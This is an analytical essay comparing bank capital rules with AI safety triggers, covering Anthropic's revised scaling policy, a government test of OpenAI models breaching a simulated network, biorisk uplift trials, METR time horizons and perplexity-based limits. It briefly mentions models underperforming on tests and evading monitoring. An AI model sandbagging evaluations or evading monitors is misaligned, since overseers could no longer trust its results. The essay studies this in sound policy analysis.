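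Regulators measure a bank's capital in two ways. The leverage ratio divides it by the bank's total assets, however risky they are. The risk-weighted ratio also divides it by assets, but counts safe assets at a fraction of their value. Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, with an average risk weight of 50%. Its leverage ratio is 4% and its risk-weighted ratio is 8%. If the bank's models then reduce the average weight to 40%, the risk-weighted ratio rises to 10% with no added capital, while the leverage ratio stays at 4%.

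Under the first international standard, Basel I, regulators sorted assets into a few categories with fixed weights. Critics thought this was too crude because a loan to a strong company needed as much capital as a loan to a weak one. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own supervisor-approved models to estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that it would fail to repay within a year.

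Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether the new system changed the estimates. German banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For a while, two banks could therefore be lending to the same firm when only one had to use its estimate to set its capital. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of default in the next year. When the estimate affected capital, it was 22% to 29% lower, so if one bank put the chance at 1%, the other would typically put it at 0.71% to 0.78%. For a typical firm, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

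Across all the loans under the new system, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if they had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates. The recession in the middle of the period is unlikely to explain this gap, because the same banks' estimates for loans that had not yet moved to the new system were not too low in this way, and the pattern continued through the recovery. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The understatement was greatest where it saved the most capital, including at banks that were short of it.

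When a loan to an existing borrower moved to the new system, the estimate did not change significantly, so bankers don't seem to have lowered the numbers on existing loans. But in 2009, estimates were too low by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it, and in 2010 the difference was about one point. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. An organisation can therefore produce biased estimates without anyone deciding to falsify one.

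Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar bias in the United States. When several banks share a large loan, US regulators collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's chance of default. The study covered 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013, and compared each estimate with the median for the same loan. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The gap between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach a percentage point, enough to raise the capital ratio on a typical set of loans by as much as a third, for example from 9% to 12%.

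Plosser and Santos still found a link between low capital and low risk estimates when they compared each bank with itself over time. They did this to check whether some banks were simply optimistic, and so both held less capital and expected fewer defaults. The link was also stronger for privately held borrowers, which outsiders know less about. The estimates from banks with less capital also explained less of the interest those banks charged, so the estimates seem to have been less informative as well as too low.

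The earlier comparison assumed that a developer understated the risk tenfold. The German banks' estimates were too low by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.4, while NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of 1,000. One likely reason for the difference is that firms default every year, so a bank whose estimates were wildly wrong would soon stand out. NASA's managers were estimating the chance of an accident that no shuttle had yet suffered. AI developers estimating the risk of a catastrophe are more like the managers, but without a record of 2,900 similar flights to check their estimates against.

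Supervision did not prevent the bias in Germany. Supervisors had to approve every model, but many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of adjustable values in total. This is a problem for the proposal that AI developers should estimate their own risk and regulators should check the results. A regulator could find nothing obviously wrong with a complicated risk model whose estimate was still too low.

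### Whether the simpler ratio gave better warning

A regulator could avoid biased estimates by ignoring risk and using the leverage ratio. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) tested how well different measures would have predicted bank failures in the financial crisis. It covered 116 banks from 25 countries, each with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 had failed, counting those that survived only because governments rescued them.

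For each measure, the researchers looked for the cutoff that best separated failed banks from survivors. A leverage ratio below about 4.15% identified 74% of the banks that failed and wrongly flagged 35% of those that survived, a difference of 39 percentage points. The best cutoff for the risk-weighted ratio gave a difference of about 22 points. The Swiss bank UBS, which needed a rescue, had a leverage ratio of 1.7%. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and also found that the leverage ratio gave better warning for large banks. For smaller banks, both ratios were useful.

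These results are weaker evidence about biased estimates than they might appear. The risk weights in the study by Aikman and colleagues came from the fixed categories of Basel I, so the banks' own models didn't affect them. The leverage ratio also gave poorer warning for US banks, which already had to meet a minimum. Most of the other banks had no reason to manage their leverage ratios for a regulator, and the ratio might have given poorer warning if they had. A capability test that predicts danger well while nothing depends on the result could likewise predict it less well once a company needs its models to pass.

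Aikman and colleagues also ran simulations in which no bank tried to influence its estimates. Even then, a bank needed roughly 20 years of data before its model was as reliable as regulators intended for an average set of company loans. Lack of data alone can therefore make a model fail, as the earlier comparison with investing also suggests. For the riskiest loans, however, the models gave better protection than the simple rules but required two to three times as much capital.

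### Why regulators kept both ratios

A leverage ratio also gives banks an incentive to hold riskier assets. With a 3% minimum, a bank needs $3 of capital for every $100 of government bonds and the same for every $100 of loans to struggling companies. The loans pay more interest, so a bank with limited capital has a reason to choose them. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018), in *Basel III Leverage Ratio*, estimated that banks constrained by the ratio increased their risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. They expected the extra capital to more than offset this added risk. Finadium's *Bank of England working paper*, a summary of later research, reports that British banks subject to the ratio did not take on riskier assets than other banks after it was introduced.

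The Federal Reserve staff memo *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (2025) says that US regulators use both risk-weighted capital requirements and a leverage ratio because each covers risks that the other misses. Regulators found that the leverage ratio had often become the requirement that limited the largest banks, discouraging them from low-risk business such as trading government bonds. In November 2025 they reduced it so that it would usually serve only as a backstop. Staff acknowledge in the memo that banks may now borrow more to take risks that the risk weights don't fully capture.

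International regulators have also limited how much a bank can gain from its own estimates. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that regulators restricted the use of banks' models partly to make banks easier to compare. Under the newest rules, low estimates can still reduce a bank's requirement, but not below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give, according to *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*.

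AI regulators could set a similar limit by requiring basic safeguards whenever a model crosses a capability trigger and letting a low risk estimate remove only the additional ones. They would also need something like the risk weights, because under a trigger alone, the same safeguards would apply whether a model was used by a hundred vetted scientists or a hundred million strangers. The rule would then give companies no reason to limit access to vetted users.

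### The pressure on Anthropic's assessments

Karnofsky describes from the inside how a demanding trigger can affect the people who apply it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework had a higher trigger for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for the automation of AI research. People generally understood that if a model crossed either one, the company would have to protect its weights from thieves working for governments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching these triggers within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time unless the company paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models heavily enough to have a similar effect.

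Declaring that a model had crossed one of these triggers could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky thought the public would have gained little from Anthropic pausing alone. He felt the company's risk assessment was under "distortive pressures", and describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

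Karnofsky published this account while arguing for the rewritten policy, and the pressure was one of his reasons for it. But the admission reflects badly on a process he had helped to run, which makes it more credible. His assurance that the decisions were reasonable is harder to assess, since people can bias a result without knowing it. Nobody has data comparable to the German loan data, which would require one group of assessors to judge Anthropic's models when the result would burden the company and another to judge the same models when it would not.

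Companies sometimes declare results that cost them money, as Anthropic did when it switched on stricter protections in 2025 and OpenAI did when it gave Astra its highest cyber rating. Both companies could afford the safeguards and carry on. These examples show that a trigger can work when the consequences are bearable, but they are weak evidence about whether a company would announce a result that might stop its business for years.

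The required safeguards can also be open to interpretation. Karnofsky recalls that people disagreed about what Anthropic's existing security standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against technically skilled employees with permission to use the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such employees, and he believes the company probably met that easier standard even without one of the main security measures it had worked on. Karnofsky also warns that staff who find a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose. A company could therefore admit that its model had crossed a trigger and still do less by choosing the easier reading of the required safeguards.

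### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, 2026. GovAI compared it with the previous version, and the main differences were these:

| Subject | Previous policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it couldn't provide the required safeguards, with an exception if rivals lacked similar ones | No promise to pause |
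| Protecting weights from government-backed thieves | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Triggers for AI research | A lower one for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress | One trigger, for models that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
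| Main duty at the AI research trigger | At the lower trigger, explain how the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Pursue the relevant goals in a public safety plan |
| Protections already in use | Required | Still required |

The single new trigger for AI research uses the definition that Anthropic was already using in practice for the higher of the two old triggers, so the company in effect removed the lower one. Under the previous policy, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable if a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement. Anthropic has since changed the wording again, and the current trigger refers to the cost of replacing its researchers.

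Anthropic's main reason for the new policy was that the danger depends on every leading developer. It argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would move ahead and it could no longer do useful safety research. It also thought that specifying safeguards for distant capability levels was too rigid. Another reason was the incentive Karnofsky describes. A company that would have to pause if it reported a dangerous capability has a strong motive not to report one. He expects assessments to be more honest now that an unwelcome conclusion has less severe consequences. Anthropic's new Risk Reports are supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is.

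Under this solution, a company can easily be honest about crossing a trigger that requires almost nothing of it, but such a trigger doesn't protect anyone. Karnofsky accepts that the new goals come with a weaker threat. He thinks public embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews will still push staff to meet them, and that people try harder for a target they can reach, as a runner goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record. He also believes no leading AI company would have paused for long because of such a policy, so in his view Anthropic gave up a promise that had little value.

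GovAI's two reviewers were at first rather negative, mostly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but became more positive as they studied the policy. If Anthropic had kept the promise, they reasoned, it could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have used the exception for careless rivals, which would have given it a motive to argue that its own model added little risk. They preferred an open admission that the company would not pause alone. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they warn that the company will mostly be "grading its own homework". They suggest some easy promises Anthropic could have made without waiting for rivals, such as requiring the board's approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability.

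Critics saw a broken promise, and some trusted Anthropic's other commitments less afterwards. Karnofsky says many people regard any loosening of such a policy as dishonourable. They wanted companies to bind themselves, and a promise can't do that if the company can withdraw it once it becomes burdensome. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions.

Anthropic made the revision when its leaders thought they might reach the higher triggers within two years, but the timing doesn't show why. A company might change a rule before it applied because the rule was inconvenient, or because preparing for it had shown that it was unworkable. Karnofsky says openly that cost played a part. He and the critics disagree about whether a pause by one company would have made the world safer, which the timing can't show either.

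GovAI worries that other companies will treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI had already changed its framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion, which the 2023 version had covered, and allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as it announced this and remained more protective than the rival. These changes don't show that OpenAI was trying to avoid a particular result. Its next revision will be more informative, because it will show whether OpenAI keeps, tightens or loosens the requirements it had to apply to Astra.

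### Cost, measurement and control of the rule

Plosser and Santos draw on a result from legal theory that applies to triggers as much as to estimates. When people report on themselves, the expected punishment for hiding bad news has to be greater than the cost of reporting it. Let *L* be what an unwelcome result costs the company, *d* the chance that someone discovers a shaded one, and *F* the penalty if they do. The company has a financial reason to be honest only when

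*d* × *F* > *L*.

If the chance of discovery is 10% and the penalty is $500 million, again with invented figures, the expected penalty is $50 million. That is enough to keep a company honest about a result that requires $10 million of safeguards, but not about one that means giving up a $2 billion model. *L* is the same whether the result is written as a probability or as a capability. A regulator can reduce the temptation by adding safeguards in several affordable steps, so that no single result is ruinous.

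The choice between estimates and triggers does affect *d*. If a company reports a one in 100,000 risk of a catastrophe and the true risk is one in 1,000, many years will probably pass without a catastrophe to expose the error. Outsiders with access to the model could check a capability test much sooner by repeating it. A rewritten trigger is the easiest to spot, because outsiders can compare the old and new texts, as GovAI did. Discovery is then almost certain, but the company may accept that if the only penalty is some lost trust.

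Independent assessors also make discovery more likely. Feynman found that the software for the shuttle's main computers was one part of the programme where standards had not slipped. A separate group tested the programs as a suspicious customer would and treated any error as very serious, and it had found only about six. But managers had recently suggested cutting these tests to save money, so the group's independence depended partly on them.

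The American banking study suggests a way to check numeric estimates without knowing the true risk. Several teams, some with no stake in the answer, could estimate the danger from the same AI model. If the developer's figure was regularly the lowest, a regulator would have reason to suspect it of understating the risk. This is an advantage of stating a number, because nobody can compare judgments that companies keep to themselves. The check would work less well if all the teams came from companies with the same interest, because the median estimate would then be too low as well. Plosser and Santos also warn that banks that know about such comparisons may report what they expect other banks to report.

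In each of these cases, people bent the part of the process they controlled. German banks couldn't change the formula for their capital requirements, but they supplied the estimates that went into it. NASA and Anthropic wrote their own rules and could revise them. Fixing a trigger in advance therefore protects against commercial pressure only if the company can't easily change it later. A regulator could prevent such changes by setting the trigger itself, but if the company still ran the tests, it would be under pressure to bend the results instead.

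## Whether a capability trigger can be observed and checked

Outsiders can catch a skewed result by repeating a company's test, but this helps only if the test measures the ability that the trigger describes. Testers see how a model performs on particular tasks. Its capability also includes what it could do on similar tasks that nobody has tried or that would be too dangerous to try. The trigger's wording determines how much of that capability is enough to require safeguards.

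### From a test score to the wording of a trigger

Anthropic's 2025 trigger for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shows where judgment comes in. A model crossed it if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

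Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that, within a year, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably beating them on one of the company's tests, a set of questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Anyone with the questions and the model can repeat this test and should get a similar score. But the score doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory, where some skills are hard to put into words, such as recognizing from subtle visual cues when a reaction is ready. Someone has to judge how well success on the questions predicts success in the laboratory.

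Suppose testers then found in a trial that the model raised a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. One reader of the policy could call this significant help because the chance had tripled. Another could disagree because 997 novices in 1,000 would still fail. Both would accept the trial's results and disagree only about what "significantly" means. With the earlier invented figures for biological attacks, an increase of 0.2 percentage points would add a yearly risk of four in 10,000, which is four times the example limit. A developer that had stated such a limit would have a reason to count the help as significant.

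Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions about existing models mostly concern whether test scores show what a model can do. Models may also underperform on tests. METR relied partly on answers from OpenAI when it checked GPT-5 for this, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

Anthropic did not publish the biological weapons attack scenarios it considered most important, because the details might encourage people to attempt them. That seems sensible, but it means most outsiders can't check whether the company tested the right steps.

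### Breaking into a simulated company network

Testers can get much closer to the real danger when the dangerous activity takes place on computers. On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a report on its test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. A model had to find a way into the network and exploit it without human help, and the institute had not planted a weakness for it to find.

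Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with a security company, SpecterOps, and followed many of the practices that experts recommend for defending a network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The results were unusually clear:

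| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts are unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate on this network were only 78%, it would have had about a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times. The older model's failures show that the network was not trivially easy. The Astra models also formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

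This is about as good as evidence for a capability trigger gets. The task closely resembles the harmful act, it is clear whether the model succeeded, and the testers worked for a government rather than the developer. A risk estimate for the same models would have required knowing the number of attackers, the state of their targets' defences and the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, which nobody could have determined in a few days of testing.

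The test still has limits. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to find out what a model can do but doesn't show how dangerous the public version is. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours and shut it out. Zero Energy is also only one network, so 12 successes on it are weaker evidence than one success on each of 12 networks would be.

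These limits matter for OpenAI's "Critical" rating. Under the company's framework, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. That is reasonable, because Zero Energy was a hardened network and the models found their own way in. But someone who counts a target as hardened only if people are actively defending it could accept all 23 successes and still want another test.

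In this case the disagreement would have had little practical effect, because OpenAI had already given both models the rating. The institute's test confirmed that rating, so it doesn't show what happens when an outside test contradicts a developer that wants to avoid the rating.

The test may also have a short useful life. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Now that a model succeeds every time, the institute can use the network to confirm that later models are at least as capable, but it can measure further improvement only in their speed and cost. The institute will need a harder network to test for any trigger above the current one.

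### Unable to show that the risk is low or high

Anthropic had much less conclusive evidence in May 2025, as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the weapons trigger to need only ordinary protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, assessed at the same time, improved more modestly and did not come close to the trigger.

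Anthropic activated the stricter protections for Opus 4 without deciding whether the model had crossed the trigger. It said it "could not rule out the need" for them and might remove them if further testing showed they weren't necessary. Jared Kaplan, the company's co-founder and chief science officer, said it was not claiming to know for sure that the model was risky, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

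Suppose a model multiplies a novice's chance of success by a factor *u*, and the evidence places *u* somewhere between *u*ₗ and *u*ₕ. Let *u∗* be the factor at which the policy requires safeguards. A developer that must show the capability is low adds safeguards unless *u*ₕ < *u∗*. A developer that waits for proof of a high capability adds them only if *u*ₗ > *u∗*. If *u∗* lies inside the range, the first developer adds safeguards and the second does not, even though their test results are the same.

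Anthropic had several kinds of evidence about biological weapons, and they did not all support the same conclusion. In one set of trials, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and contained far fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic called such trials "imperfect proxies" because they don't measure hands-on skill, access to materials or persistence.

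A laboratory pilot in 2024 found no sign that Claude helped, but it had only eight participants, and all of them, including those without AI, did surprisingly well on the basic procedures. In September 2025 Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that appears to be this study. Participants with little experience attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks used to build a virus from its genetic code: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. One group could use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT), and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

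Only nine people in the whole trial finished, so this result is too imprecise to show whether the models helped. The best estimate is that AI multiplied the chance of success by 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

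Whether the trial can show that these models reached the trigger depends on what "significantly assist" means, and Anthropic's policy did not specify how much more likely success must become. If the phrase means at least twice as likely, the trial can't settle the question, because the true factor could be 2.6 or could be below one. If it means at least three times as likely, the whole interval falls short, and a developer could cite the trial as evidence that these models had not crossed the trigger.

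Other results from the trial give some reason for caution. The AI group succeeded more often than the internet group on four of the five individual tasks. Among participants who finished the study, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the internet group. Because the researchers compared several tasks, one clear difference is fairly weak evidence by itself.

Computer-based tests gave a much more alarming result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The exception was a long virology exercise on which the two groups scored about the same. The researchers suspected that this was because everyone received the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. This study and the laboratory trial used different tasks, so the contrast doesn't prove that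 AI advice loses its value in the laboratory. But a developer that ran only the computer tests would have been much more worried than one that ran only the laboratory trial.

This helps explain why, as Karnofsky reported, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months after it activated the protections. The company could act in May 2025 only because it had put the burden of proof on showing that the capability was low. That supports using triggers to act before the evidence is complete, but it weakens the claim that testers can simply see whether a model has crossed one. As models improve and pass more of the easy tests, this burden of proof may also force a developer to keep expensive protections on many models that would never have helped anyone build a weapon.

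### Why research ability is getting harder to measure

Some triggers concern a model's ability to do AI research. A common measure is METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

METR's time-horizon estimates become less precise as models reach the limit of the available tasks. In March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the range was wide mainly because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. There were also few very long tasks, and for many of them METR had guessed how long a person would need. This result could not have shown whether the model had passed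 a trigger set at 24 hours.

METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, so those people's results are no longer much use for measuring better models.

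Longer tasks also take a lot of human work to prepare. If two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, they need 3,200 hours in total, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. At the current rate of doubling, the best models would go from 27-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks in less than a month.

Researchers are more certain about how fast AI time horizons are growing than about how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Because a trigger depends on the length of the horizon, an error of that size would bring in safeguards more than four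 months too early or too late if horizons double every 3.6 months.

Easily checked tasks may also not represent research as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can easily train models in these fields because a computer can check the answers.

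A model could therefore pass every automatic test of research ability and still be poor at choosing what to study, and if it had improved at this, the tests would not show it. Testers can ask experts to grade its choices, but the result then depends on the experts' judgment.

Results from everyday use can also differ greatly from test results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from test scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the projection and from differences in how the companies define a task. Even so, a developer that applied the same trigger to both kinds of data could easily reach opposite conclusions.

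METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured more directly how much AI speeds up research. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is closer to what a trigger for AI research is meant to detect, but the pilot covered only one well-defined task and had no group working without AI.

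An assessment of a whole company comes closer still, but is much harder for outsiders to check. METR estimated that the pace of AI research and development at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, and that AI was probably the main cause. But the true figure could have been anything from a 30% speed-up to a tripling (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). A trigger set at a doubling would fall inside that range.

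Readers could not easily examine the estimate either, so in this case a capability was no easier to verify than a probability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but it cautions that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it would not have settled the disagreement.

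### A limit on how well a model predicts text

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a much simpler measure on November 22, 2026. Developers begin building a language model with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. They divide the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. To test the result, they use text that the model has not seen. If the test text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th correct token a probability of *pᵢ*, then

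loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

The sum runs over all *N* tokens. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be four, as if it were choosing at random among four options each time. Loss and perplexity both fall as predictions improve.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many methods AI developers use mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a vast amount of text. If that is right, prediction quality is a good guide to overall AI progress. He wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's figures, even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

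Under his proposal, each developer could adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. This is a very general capability trigger. It avoids words like "significantly", but someone still has to decide what counts as adequate monitoring.

The loss figures do show an important change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A developer can also calculate a model's loss before training ends, so a limit on loss could take effect earlier than one based on most capability evaluations.

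Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

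Kaplan supports this by comparing loss with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many test results into one score and allows for how difficult each test is, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
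| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 is far more capable. A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 has the higher capability score. The same pattern is weaker among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

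Another drawback Kaplan lists is that a developer can change the measured loss by organizing the training or formatting the evaluation differently. A limit on loss makes this worse because the developer would want a bad score, which is easier to produce than the good score it wants on most tests, where it has to improve the model or cheat. For example, if a developer made one correct token in every 100 about 11 times less probable, the average loss would rise by 0.024. That would take a model from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.900 while leaving its other predictions almost unchanged.

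Kaplan also warns that a limit would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This is a stronger objection than the other two because it would apply even if every company reported its loss honestly. The limit would change how companies build AI, so the loss would become a worse guide to capability than it was when Pachocki proposed using it.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress could continue under a limit on loss. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity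 was 52% as fast (confidence interval 35% to 75%).

If this carries over to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially if a limit meant developers could improve a model only through post-training and extra computation while it answers. He points out that halving the speed might still be worthwhile. He also got much the same result with code, web pages and other text, which answers the criticism that newer models look better in OpenAI's data because developers train them on more code.

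Comparing companies would take further work because each one currently measures loss on its own code. Outsiders can compare how quickly the curves fall, but not the loss figures. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that different ways of dividing text into tokens give different scores. It quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Without that knowledge, regulators could check whether a model had passed a limit but would have no good reason to choose one limit over another.

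### What developers give up for an easy measurement

Training computation is even easier to measure than loss, because a developer can calculate it before training begins. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, revealed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, notes that these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capability. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ would not have covered them. The EU's limit is ten times lower and could cover more of them, but it would still do little to identify which ones were dangerous.

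Developers often have to choose between a quantity they can measure early and precisely and one that is close to the harm they want to prevent:

| Measure | When a developer can have the result | What it still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | How much capability the computation will produce |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | What later training will add, and which loss is dangerous |
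| Biology questions | Once the model can answer them | Whether the answers would help someone in a laboratory |
| Simulated network | After hours or days of runs | Whether the model would succeed against active defenders |
| Laboratory trial | After months, when newer models may be out | Whether the result applies to a real weapon and to those newer models |

The simulated network test is unusual in being both quick and close to a real attack, so triggers are easier to verify for cyberattacks than for biological weapons or AI research. Companies still tend to use the same kind of trigger for all three, and readers can't tell from the phrase "below the threshold" how good the evidence is.

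Developers can reduce the problem by using measures in sequence, so that no single measure has to be both early and accurate. A sharp fall in loss could require a round of capability evaluations, and a worrying result on those could require a trial with volunteers. According to oaoage, Anthropic favours several measures, including general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The speed-up of AI research is close to what many people fear, but METR's attempt to measure it at Anthropic produced a range from 1.3 to 3 and a report without most of its best evidence.

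## Whether a judgment built into a trigger can be found and corrected

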